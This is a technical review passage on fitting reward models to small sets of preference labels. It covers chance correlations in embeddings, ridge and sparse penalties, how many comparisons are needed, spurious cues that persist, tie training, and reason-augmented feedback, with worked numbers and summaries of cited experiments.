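Real embedding coordinates are correlated with one another, which lowers the effective number of independent tries, but the largest chance correlation depends only weakly on that number. If the 4,096 coordinates carried just 400 independent signals, the largest chance correlation among 300 pairs would still be about 0.18, and with 40 signals it would be about 0.14. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 irrelevant features, first all independent and then with 500 of them correlated at 0.8, and the distribution of the largest correlation changed little. However, when coordinates are correlated, a single chance correlation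 appears in many of them at once, so it can be mistaken for a broad and consistent pattern.

The same work covers the best combination of several irrelevant features. For independent features and large samples, the squared correlation of the best combination of s features, multiplied by the number of examples, behaves like the sum of the s largest squared normal values. By this approximation, the best ten of 4,096 irrelevant features would together reach a correlation of roughly 0.6 with the labels of 300 pairs. In a dataset on 90 people, Fan and colleagues used 25 of 47,292 gene activity measurements to fit the activity of another gene, and the correlation was 0.92. They argue that such a correlation is impressive only if it is higher than the best 25 irrelevant measurements would achieve.

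### What 300 labels can establish

Suppose someone names one suspected cue before looking at the labels, and the two outputs in each of 300 pairs differ on that cue. The observed rate of agreement between cue and labels has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or 0.029, so the 95% interval is about ±6 percentage points (1.96 standard errors). If the cue agrees with the labels 60% of the time, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 66%. This range excludes the 50% expected by chance, but the cue's influence could still be faint or fairly strong.

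Searching for cues after seeing the labels requires much stronger evidence. In the Bonferroni-corrected test of Gardner and colleagues, allowing a 5% chance of even one false alarm among 4,096 features gives a z of about 4.4. With n = 300 pairs, the threshold ½ + z/(2√n) is about 63%, or 188 pairs. A cue with a true rate of 60% would reach it less than one time in five, while one with a true rate of 70% would almost always reach it. Someone who names ten cues in advance needs only about 58%, so it helps to write down suspected cues before looking at the labels.

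| Pairs that differ in the property | Standard deviation of a chance correlation | Largest of 4,096 chance correlations | 95% interval for one cue named in advance | Agreement needed after searching 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.38 | ±10 points | 72% |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.22 | ±6 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.12 | ±3 points | 57% |
| 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.022 | ±0.6 points | 51% |

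A pair counts only if its two pictures differ in the property. If only 100 of the 300 pairs have a boat in one picture but not the other, the first row applies to boats.

Held-out accuracy is also uncertain when labels are few. If 60 of the 300 pairs are held out and the reward predicts 70% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 58% to 82%. A five-point difference between two rewards measured on the same 60 pairs could easily be due to chance.

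For a linear head, the *Fisher information matrix* extends the calculation to all the weights at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it as the sum over all pairs of

δδᵀ · p(1 − p)

where δ is the difference vector and p is the probability that A wins. In large samples, the inverse of this matrix gives the uncertainty of the fitted weights. A pair adds most to the matrix if its two outputs differ a lot and the evaluator could still go either way. As Shen and colleagues put it, matching a chess champion against a beginner teaches little about the ability of either. Each pair adds information along one direction only, so 300 pairs leave at least 3,796 directions of a 4,096-number embedding about which the labels contain no information at all.

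Shen and colleagues choose which pairs an evaluator should label next by looking for the batch that makes the matrix's determinant largest. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and this method was among the best and most stable. Letting the evaluator compare answers to different prompts also made labelling considerably more efficient. Choosing pairs well makes each label more informative, but 300 labels still cover at most 300 directions.

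### Penalties on the weights

*Regularisation* adds a preference for simple rewards to the fit, usually as a penalty on large weights. It guarantees that the loss has a minimum and determines which of the many perfectly fitting heads training produces.

A *ridge penalty* adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the total loss. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the data, which gives

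w = (1/λ) · Σ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the embedding of the preferred output in pair i minus that of the rejected one, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice. The weights are a sum of the observed differences, so the head gives no weight to directions in which no pair differed. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming before seeing any labels that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero.

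A ridge penalty shrinks the weights on chance correlations but doesn't remove them, and many small weights can together outweigh an intended feature. Suppose a head is trained on 300 pairs with about 4,096 independent features, all on the same scale, and the only relevant one is humour, whose correlation with the labels is 0.20. Under a strong ridge penalty, each weight is proportional to the feature's sample correlation with the labels. For a new pair, humour then moves the score gap up or down by 0.20, while the irrelevant features together add noise with a standard deviation of √(4,096/300), or 3.7. The head would predict about 50.4% of new choices correctly, whereas humour alone would predict 60%. It would still predict nearly every training pair correctly, because the weights include each training pair's own difference vector. This is a worst case, and heads on pretrained embeddings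 usually do much better.

A *sparse penalty*, also known as an ℓ1 penalty or the lasso, adds β times the sum of the absolute weights to the average loss. It pulls each weight toward zero with strength β, however small the weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless the data pull harder than that. When all weights are zero, every predicted probability is one half, and the data pull on a standardised feature's weight with a strength of half the feature's correlation with the labels. The pull on humour's weight is therefore 0.10. With 300 pairs, the strongest chance correlation produces a pull of 0.11, so any β large enough to keep that feature's weight at zero also keeps humour's at zero. With 1,000 pairs, the strongest chance correlation produces a pull of only 0.06, and a β of 0.08 would give humour a nonzero weight while excluding nearly all the irrelevant features. In this example,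 a sparse penalty becomes much more useful somewhere between 300 and 1,000 labels.

People usually choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, rotating the parts. This doesn't guarantee that the selected features are related to the labels by more than chance. Fan and Zhou (*Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions*, 2015) used a lasso to predict whether 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a cancer, would survive three years without a relapse or similar event.

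The data were the activity of 10,707 genes, so the problem resembled fitting a few hundred labels on a large embedding. With ten-fold cross-validation, the lasso kept 40 genes. Fan and Zhou then estimated how well the best 40 genes would fit if no gene were related to survival, and the actual fit was not significantly better. Only models with 17 genes or fewer beat this benchmark. The larger model might still have predicted new patients fairly well, but its fit was not evidence that those 40 genes were related to survival.

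### Sparse preference learning

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out how much sparsity helps when a reward is learned from comparisons. They assume that only k of the d features have non-zero weights, as with a phone buyer who cares only about price, camera and interface. The error is the average squared difference between the fitted and true score gaps, and the rates below omit constant factors.

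| Setting | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Any weights, best possible method | d/n |
| k non-zero weights, best possible method | (k/n) · log(d/k) |
| k non-zero weights, ℓ1 penalty, few assumptions | √((k/n) · log d) |
| k non-zero weights, ℓ1 penalty, restricted-eigenvalue condition | (k/n) · log d |

The best possible method in the sparse case would try every set of k features. That is impossible in practice, so the ℓ1 penalty serves as a substitute that a computer can solve. The logarithm arises because the method has to search for the right features, and it grows slowly with d for the same reason that the largest chance correlation does.

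With 4,096 features, 300 pairs and k = 20, the first rate is 13.7 and the second is 0.35. This comparison overstates the second rate's advantage because Yao and colleagues measure error on the training pairs. Those pairs differ in at most 300 independent directions, so the first rate should be capped at 300/300, or 1. Low error on the training pairs also doesn't ensure good predictions on new ones. The theory guarantees those only under the restricted-eigenvalue condition, which roughly requires that the other features cannot almost cancel out the effect of a few important ones. Embedding coordinates that closely track one another may violate this condition.

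The sparsity assumption is also more plausible for named properties than for embedding coordinates. A phone buyer may care about only three properties, but a language model's embedding can spread each of them over hundreds of coordinates.

Even so, the penalty helped in practice. Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B, whose embedding has 2,048 numbers, and trained only a linear head on human preferences between chatbot answers. They set β to 0.5/√n without tuning it and repeated each run five times. Accuracy on test pairs was at least 3% better than without the ℓ1 penalty. The head kept about 92 of its weights (4.5%) with 800 training pairs and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. Results were similar on a second dataset, of answers written by people. When they fine-tuned whole models on the full datasets, the penalty added only about one point.

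The 800-pair runs are within the size range of a small feedback set, but their labels came from many people rather than one evaluator. The baseline had no ℓ1 penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse penalties beat a well-tuned ridge penalty. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining coordinates represent things people wanted, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

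### How many comparisons a reward model needs

In 2022, the evidence suggested that a few hundred comparisons would teach a language-based reward model almost nothing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fine-tuned reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all built on OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Another reward model, with 6 billion parameters, provided the training labels by comparing pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

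One possible explanation was that small datasets simply meant too few training steps. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over, which takes as many steps as going through 8,000 once. The loss on unused comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693, was

- 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons,
- 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000,
- 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

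The extra passes also didn't change how well the reward selected answers. The models had too few distinct comparisons. Inconsistent labels can't explain the result either, because the evaluator always chose the answer it scored higher.

The figure of 2,000 is not a general law, however. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models didn't pass the threshold much earlier, and noted that this contradicted other internal OpenAI findings and might be peculiar to their setup. Their reward models also had to learn preferences over many kinds of task, which is harder than learning one person's taste in one kind of picture.

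Newer base models can yield useful rewards from far fewer labels. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a small network on its embeddings, using 100 to 50,000 human preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They used the resulting reward to pick the best of 16 answers to each new prompt, then scored the picks with a separate, much more extensively trained reward model. The average score was 0.68 with 100 training pairs and 1.43 with 1,000. The zero point of such scores is arbitrary, but the rise shows that the reward improved considerably between 100 and 1,000 pairs, a range in which Gao and colleagues' models had barely improved. Fine-tuning the whole model on the 1,000 pairs gave 1.49, hardly better than the frozen embedding. On a summarisation task, the frozen embedding did slightly better than fine-tuning, at 0.78 against 0.69.

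Tao and colleagues also tried to get more from the labels by training a second small network to produce slightly altered copies of the embeddings, then pairing copies of preferred answers with copies of rejected ones. With 100 real pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. With 1,000 pairs, both much smaller and much larger alterations gave clearly worse results. The copies act as regularisation because they discourage a reward that depends on the exact position of each example. But they contain no new judgments, so if most of the preferred answers happen to share an irrelevant property, most of their copies will too.

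These experiments differ from Gao and colleagues' in their tasks, labels, measures and base model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the base model alone. Liu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the base model matters. They trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs. On a benchmark of choosing the best answer, the reward model built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 68.8%, and the one built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 76.2%. At a scale nearer to a small feedback set, *GFRIEND* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on about 3,000 samples sometimes matched models trained on a full dataset.

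A better embedding makes the intended features stand out more, so they are more likely to predict the labels better than features that match them by chance. It doesn't narrow the ±6-point interval, which depends only on the number of labels.

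## Correlations that more labels do not remove

Chance correlations fade as labels accumulate, but some cues keep predicting the labels however many are collected. Moya and colleagues argue that a reward fitted to such labels keeps rewarding the cue even with unlimited data from the same source. If so, an evaluator who labels 3,000 pairs instead of 300 only gets a more precise estimate of a faulty reward. The argument holds only under some conditions, and whether more labelling is worth the effort depends on whether those conditions are met.

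### The argument

Moya and colleagues divide the features of an output into causal ones (the intended features of earlier sections), which determine its value, and spurious ones, which do not. They assume that spurious features don't affect the evaluator's preference, so each has a weight of zero in the true reward. They analyse DPO with fixed features and show in an appendix that fitting a linear reward, which this section covers, is a special case.

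As in any Bradley–Terry fit, each pair pulls the weights along its difference vector, preferred minus rejected. For small score gaps, the strength of this pull is close to ½ − gap/4. (The error in that straight line is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1.) Training stops when the pulls average to zero. Let μ be the average difference vector, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of its coordinates. The weights w then satisfy

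Σw = 2μ

Suppose there is one intended feature and one cue, both with unit variance, and their differences have a correlation of ρ. Preferred outputs lead rejected ones by μᵢ on the intended feature and by μ꜀ on the cue. Solving the two equations gives

weight on the cue = 2(μ꜀ − ρμᵢ) / (1 − ρ²)

The two terms in the bracket are the two channels in the argument. The first, which Moya and colleagues call *mean bias*, gives the cue a positive weight because preferred outputs have more of it. The second, which they call *correlation leakage*, depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the intended feature, and it operates even if preferred outputs have no more of the cue than rejected ones. When the correlation is positive, this term is negative, so on its own it would make the reward penalise the cue.

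If the intended feature and the cue have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, and the leads are 0.40 on the feature and 0.36 on the cue, mean bias adds 2.00 to the cue's weight and leakage subtracts 1.78, leaving 0.22. The intended feature gets a weight of 0.62. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so labeling more of them would not change these weights.

Moya and colleagues split the reward's error in later use into two terms. The *estimation term* arises because a finite sample gives imprecise weights, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. The *shift term* is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the relation between the cue and quality has changed since training. If nothing has changed, the weight on the cue does no harm. In the example, preferred outputs score 0.33 higher on average. If their lead on the cue reverses from 0.36 to −0.36 while their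 lead on the intended feature stays the same, this gap falls to 0.17.

### When the two channels cancel

Suppose the evaluator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in the intended features alone, and the embedding contains those features. The true weights, with zero on the cue, then reproduce the evaluator's choice probabilities exactly. Unless some feature is an exact weighted sum of the others, all other weights give a higher average loss. Logistic regression without a penalty therefore converges to a weight of zero on the cue as labels are added, however strongly the cue correlates with quality.

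The formula gives the same result. If only the intended feature affects the choice, the evaluator's verdict adds no information about the cue once the difference in the intended feature is known. Preferred outputs then lead on the cue only because they lead on the intended feature. If the two are related linearly, their lead on the cue is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. Mean bias contributes 1.78 and leakage contributes −1.78, so the two cancel.

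The theorem by Moya and colleagues does not cover this case. They prove that the weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero for all problems outside a set of measure zero. When the intended features alone decide the labels, an exact cancellation follows from the way the labels arose. It would be extremely unlikely if μ and Σ were arbitrary numbers, but here they are not.

In their discussion, Moya and colleagues correctly reply that the theory doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, because it depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. But this doesn't restore the conclusion, because the cancellation in the formula doesn't require that model either when the cue and the intended feature are linearly related. The conclusion depends on whether the cue predicts the labels better than the intended features in the embedding already do. In the first example it did, since its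 lead was 0.36 and the intended feature accounted for only 0.32.

A cue that comes from the choice of candidates may agree with 60% of the labels however many are collected. Its weight in a fitted reward can still approach zero as labels are added, provided that the embedding captures the qualities behind those labels. This qualifies what an earlier section said about bullet points.

### What keeps weight on a cue

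Moya and colleagues also reply that the same pattern appears in experiments where their approximations fail. The experiments differ in how the labels arise, and most include an extra condition that gives the cue a lasting weight.

| Experiment | What decides the labels | Why the cue gets weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no simulated evaluator | Preferred outputs lead on all features by construction | The cue predicts labels on its own |
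| Linear, evaluator uses every feature | Intended features and cues | The cue sways the evaluator |
| Linear, evaluator uses intended features only | Intended features | No lasting reason |
| Five items | Intended features | The cue never varies alone |
| Neural network | A hidden quality score | The cue tracks quality more closely than the intended features do |
| Hotels | Price, distance, stars and amenities | The cue is a simpler guide to the same ranking |

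The first three experiments used 10,000 pairs, five intended features and five spurious ones. Without a simulated evaluator, the learned weights approached the values that the formula predicts. When the evaluator used only the intended features, the weight on the spurious features rose above the prediction, then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the excess to score gaps too large for the approximation. The downward drift would also be expected if the weight were slowly returning to zero. When the evaluator used every feature, the spurious features kept their weight, but such an evaluator breaks the assumption that spurious features do not affect preferences.

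In the five-item experiment, the cue varied in only one comparison, and an intended feature with a true weight of 0.1 varied by exactly the same amount there. The labels therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. A learner that starts from zero splits the 0.1 equally between the cue and the feature, and further comparisons of the same items cannot correct this. The theorem formally excludes this case too, because it requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. An evaluator can fix the problem by comparing other outputs, in which the cue and the intended feature vary independently.

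The neural-network experiment gives the strongest evidence that more labels may not help. A simulated evaluator chose between outputs using a hidden quality score for each. Instead of the score, the network saw a scrambled mixture of ten noisy readings of it (the intended features), together with ten spurious features and one extra shortcut number. Moya and colleagues then reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality, and tested the network on new pairs. Its accuracy was about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

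The listed settings explain why. Each intended reading had noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the spread of quality, so averaging all ten recovers quality to within about 0.32. The shortcut had a slope of 6 on quality and noise of only 0.15, so it recovers quality to within 0.025. Relying on the shortcut was therefore the best way to predict labels on data from the training source, and even unlimited labels from that source would not have changed this.

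Even one noisy reading and one moderately good cue are enough to produce a lasting weight. Let quality have unit variance, let the reading equal quality plus noise of the same variance, and let a unit-variance cue correlate with quality at 0.8. The least-squares weights for predicting quality solve

2a + 0.8b = 1
0.8a + b = 0.8

which gives a = 0.26 for the reading and b = 0.59 for the cue. The cue gets more than twice the weight of the intended feature, even though the evaluator ignores it and there is no sampling error at all.

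An embedding will often capture the features a reward is meant to use only imperfectly. No pretrained network records exactly what one person means by good composition, so any cue that helps predict the rest of that person's judgments can keep some weight. A misspecified reward has the same effect. If an evaluator likes moderately bright pictures best, a linear head cannot represent that preference using brightness alone, so it will use any other property that happens to distinguish moderately bright pictures. In both cases, a better representation of the intended features would reduce the weight on the cue, but more labels of the same kind would not.

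There is weaker evidence that language models keep relying on spurious cues as labels are added. Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better. Other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, were not part of the formula but tracked its result in training, with a correlation strength of 0.99. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and 64% when the relation was reversed. The model clearly used the irrelevant details, but the experiment kept the number of ordinary pairs fixed, so it can't show whether the model would have stopped relying on them after training on 50,000 pairs.

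### How a penalty moves weight onto a cue

A penalty on large weights can also lead a reward model to rely on a cue, and the effect is largest when labels are few. This can happen even if the embedding contains the intended feature, the evaluator ignores the cue, and the sample has no chance correlations.

Take two features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and let the true weights be 1 for the intended feature and 0 for the cue. With unlimited data, plain least squares recovers those weights. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, which adds λ to each diagonal entry of the equations. For λ = 1 they become

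2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1
0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8

The right-hand sides are the covariances of the two features with the true score. The solution is w₁ = 0.40 and w₂ = 0.24. An output with two extra units of the cue now gains 0.48 points, more than the 0.40 points gained by an output one unit better on what the evaluator wants.

The penalty has this effect because it squares each weight, so one large weight adds more to the penalty than two smaller weights with the same sum. A weight of 1 adds 1, whereas two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. If a cue usually rises and falls with the intended feature, splitting the weight between them greatly reduces the penalty and loses little accuracy.

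| Penalty λ | Weight on intended feature | Weight on cue | Cue's weight relative to intended feature's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 77% |

The last column matters for ranking, but the overall shrinkage does not, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the order of the outputs unchanged.

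Here λ is the penalty per pair. A total penalty of 300 gives λ = 1 with 300 pairs, 0.1 with 3,000, and 0.01 with 30,000, where the cue has almost no weight. More labels therefore remove this kind of reliance, as long as the penalty per pair falls as labels are added.

With few labels, the ridge penalty often has to be strong. Suppose an evaluator's taste depends a little on each of d independent features, with normally distributed weights. With n labeled pairs, the penalty that predicts best is then d/n per pair, multiplied by the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. If noise and signal are equal, the best penalty for 4,096 features is 13.7 with 300 pairs and 0.14 with 30,000. In the two-feature example, those penalties would give the cue 78% and 22% of the intended feature's weight. Someone with 300 labels therefore has to choose between a weak penalty, which lets chance correlations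 into the reward, and a strong one, which spreads weight onto everything that truly correlates with the intended features. Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so using it instead doesn't avoid this trade-off.

Moya and colleagues fitted linear rewards to between 200 and 50,000 pairs, with labels that depended only on the intended features and cues that correlated with those features at 0.75. When they reversed the cues, accuracy levelled off just below 50%. With enough pairs, an unpenalised fit would have done equally well with and without the reversal. Their fit used a tiny ridge penalty and also capped the length of the weight vector at 1. The cap may explain part of the result, because a cap that binds acts like a penalty that does not weaken as pairs are added.

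But if the features have equal variances, the cap can't be the whole explanation, and something else in the set-up must have favoured the cues. Under a ridge penalty, the cue's weight never exceeds the correlation times the intended feature's weight. With the cue reversed, at least 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of the intended feature's effect would therefore remain, and accuracy would stay above 50%.

### Training on ties

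Ordinary labels may never correct the reward, so Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training set. A tie is a pair of outputs that the evaluator values equally but that differ in incidental properties. *Tie training* labels one output of each tie, chosen at random, as the winner and leaves the loss function unchanged.

Random labels on two equally good answers push their scores together. Suppose the current reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. A label that agrees widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, because the model already gave that outcome a probability of 88%, while a label that disagrees narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88. The average push therefore narrows the gap, and it reaches zero only when the two scores are equal. The weights on the intended features receive no push, because those features don't differ within the pair.

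When only a few dozen ties are labelled at random, the labels may favour the cue by chance. Including each tie twice, once with each label, prevents this. Christiano and colleagues did the equivalent by recording half a vote for each output when their evaluators had no preference.

Ties act like a ridge penalty that applies only to the properties in which the tied outputs differ. In the simplest case of the theory, if ties make up a share t of the training pairs and their variance on the cue is v times that of ordinary pairs, tie training multiplies the weight on the cue by at most

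(1 − t) / (1 − t + tv)

With 100 ties added to 300 ordinary pairs and v = 5, the factor is 0.375. The theorem behind this bound also requires that the set of ties not strengthen the cue's other sources of weight. In simulations with 8,000 pairs, the learned weights followed the formula closely.

In the ridge example, adding the same 100 ties to the 300 pairs while keeping the total penalty at 300 lowers the weight on the cue from 0.24 to 0.12 and raises the weight on the intended feature from 0.40 to 0.45. Raising the ridge penalty instead would have shrunk both weights.

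In the hotel task, Moya and colleagues made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality. They randomly gave one hotel in each pair the best values on all the irrelevant details and the other the worst. The next table shows the share of correct choices when ties made up 30% of the training set.

| Training data | Usual relation | No relation | Reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
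| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models saw more data, but the last two rows used the same number of ties, so the ten-point difference between them under the reversed relation must come from the kind of tie. Raising the share of ties from zero to 10% (about 556 ties) increased accuracy under the reversed relation by 11.4 points, half the gain from raising it to 50%. The ties helped even though the hotels in each pair differed slightly in quality.

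The results are less encouraging for small feedback sets. In the neural-network experiment, ties raised accuracy under the reversed relation from 25% to about 70%, but only with around 32,000 training pairs. Moya and colleagues report that ties had little visible effect with small training sets, the smallest of which had 2,000 pairs. They explain that the estimation term dominates in small sets, meaning the reward is wrong mainly because its weights are imprecise, so correcting one systematic error makes little difference. However, this network learned from scratch, whereas the pretrained hotel model benefited from a few hundred ties. A linear head on a good embedding might benefit too, but this is a guess, because none of the neural-network or language-model experiments had as few as 300 ordinary pairs.

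### Choosing which ties to use

Confirming that the outputs in a tie are equally good takes time that evaluators could use for ordinary labels. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore worked out in *Selective Tie Learning* which ties most reduce reliance on cues.

When a tie is a small addition to the training set, its effect on the reward model's reliance on spurious cues is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the tie pushes on the model, which depends on the gap between the scores the model currently gives the two outputs. If the scores are already equal, the tie has no effect. The second is the direction of the push, which can reduce the model's reliance on cues or increase it once training has readjusted the remaining weights.

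Calculating the second factor requires the curvature of the loss and either knowledge of the spurious features or an estimate of their influence from a separate set of ties. *Selective Tie Learning* uses a much simpler rule. It fits the reward to the ordinary pairs, scores every candidate tie, and keeps those with the largest score gaps. If the differences within ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in ordinary pairs, this rule is the best on average among those that use only the gaps.

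In a linear simulation, 100 ties chosen by this rule did as well as about 300 chosen at random. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a version of the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed relation was 92.1% with 500 chosen ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. A second task used pairs of answers in which the safer one always won and usually contained more of one emoji. To create ties, the researchers removed every emoji from a safe answer and paired the result with the original. When the emoji relation was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 chosen ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. The more elaborate calculation did no better than the simple rule on either task.

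These runs used at least 1,000 ordinary pairs, and every tie was a tie by construction. With a real evaluator, a large score gap between two outputs labelled as tied may mean that the reward is relying on a cue, or that one output is better and someone mislabelled the pair. The simple rule of choosing the largest gaps will select both kinds of pair. It is safer to use the rule to decide which candidate ties to show the evaluator, and to train only on those the evaluator confirms.

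*Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to create reliable ties and how many to use. A program can edit an output's emojis or length and leave its content intact, but editing a less tangible quality such as tone may also change something the evaluator cares about.

### Asking the evaluator for reasons

Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so another way to get more from a small feedback set is to ask why the evaluator preferred an output. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ReCouPLe. The main test uses a simulated robot arm and two cubes of different sizes. The evaluator wants the robot to handle the larger cube, but within each task that cube is always the same colour, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone whether size or colour matters.

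ReCouPLe uses a frozen language model to turn the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns the robot's behaviour into a vector φ of the same length. The method then splits φ into a part that points along ψ,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

and a remainder at right angles to it. The reward is the product of φ with a vector for the task description, so it splits into two parts in the same way. Training fits the evaluator's choices using only the part of the reward that lies along the reason. In the stricter version of the method, a second term pushes the remainders of the two behaviours towards equal scores, so colour has no opportunity to explain the choice. A looser version only requires the part along the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does. A third term keeps the reward from collapsing entirely onto the reason.

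The equal-scores condition treats each pair as a tie in everything except the stated reason. Unlike tie training, it needs no extra pairs, but it depends on the reason being right and complete.

Hwang and colleagues tested the rewards after swapping the cubes' colours. The table gives accuracy for rewards trained jointly on two tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing it in a bin. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other.

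| Labels per task | Picking, no reasons | Picking, strict ReCouPLe | Placing, no reasons | Placing, strict ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% | 77% | 92% |

The first three rows are some of the few results on spurious cues that vary the number of labels within the range of a small feedback set. Adding reasons to the labels helped at every size, and on the picking task 200 labels with reasons gave better results than 2,000 without. Adding more labels without reasons also reduced the confusion somewhat on both tasks, but the gains were uneven, and accuracy stayed well below the near-perfect scores on cubes with their usual colours. These are averages over three training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

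Accuracy depends on how the method uses the reasons. A simpler alternative, which also trained the network to predict the choices from the reason but did not separate the remainder, scored 62% on the picking task with 1,000 labels, hardly better than using no reasons. Removing ReCouPLe's condition on the remainder lowered its average accuracy over the two tasks from 87% to 73%.

Not every label needs a reason. When Hwang and colleagues supplied reasons for only a quarter of the 1,000 pairs per task, accuracy was still 78% for picking and 94% for placing. The benefit was larger when the network worked from camera images, with 500 pairs per task. After the colour swap, a reward trained on picking alone, without reasons, chose correctly only 17% of the time. Strict ReCouPLe reached 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% when trained on four.

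However, the labels and reasons came from a simulation that always had access to the true reason, and size was the only thing that mattered in the cube experiments. When the wording of the reason was varied with 16 paraphrases, accuracy on the picking task rose from 82% to 87%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. A wrong reason could do more damage than a missing one, because the method would tie the reward to it. For example, if someone chose a picture for its composition but said "I liked the blue", the reward would learn a cue it should ignore. Some wrong reasons could still point the reward in the right direction, since a person who was swayed by the blue but sincerely credits the composition probably wants the reward to follow composition.

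## Which cues are learned first, and what pretraining changes

In the cube experiments of Hwang and colleagues, size and colour predicted the labels for the picking task equally well, but the reward model trained on this task from camera images, without reasons, relied on colour. This preference must therefore have come from how the network learns or how its inputs represent the two properties.

### Predictive features and available features

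*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that helps prediction only in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in later use it carries none. This definition fits the lasting weights of the previous section, where a cue predicted the labels better than the embedding's representation of the intended feature did. It doesn't fit the cubes, where size alone determined every label and colour added nothing, so something other than prediction has to decide between the two features.

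*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, its statistical value, from its *availability*, which is whatever makes a model more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would suggest. Networks sometimes prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one. In experiments that varied both quantities, this bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth. This favours training only a linear head, although the network that produced the embedding is itself deep.

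*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple functions before complex ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures simplicity by description length. The best rule minimises the total number of bits needed to write down the rule and then the labels given the rule. The feature this rule uses therefore depends on the number of labels.

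Suppose a cue matches 70% of an evaluator's labels and the intended feature matches 80%. Encoding each label takes 0.88 bits given the cue and 0.72 bits given the intended feature, a difference of 0.16 bits. If the intended feature takes 50 more bits to describe, the combined description of feature and labels is shorter with the cue up to about 310 labels, and shorter with the intended feature after that. If pretraining has given the network a compact way to express the intended feature, it might take only 10 more bits to describe than the cue, and the switch would come at about 63 labels. The bit counts are invented, but they show how pretraining could matter most for small feedback sets.

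Simplicity bias can also protect a model from a cue, because it favours whichever feature is stronger in the input, and that may be the intended one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel that predicted the label to images of handwritten digits. When the pixel was faint, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, because gradient descent concentrated on the digit, which was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.

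### When the cue is learned first

Fazla and Hashemi worked out a condition for this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature that always matches the label, and a spurious cue that matches it in a share α of examples. The strengths β^c and β^s measure how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on other examples through the core feature and the spurious cue, respectively.

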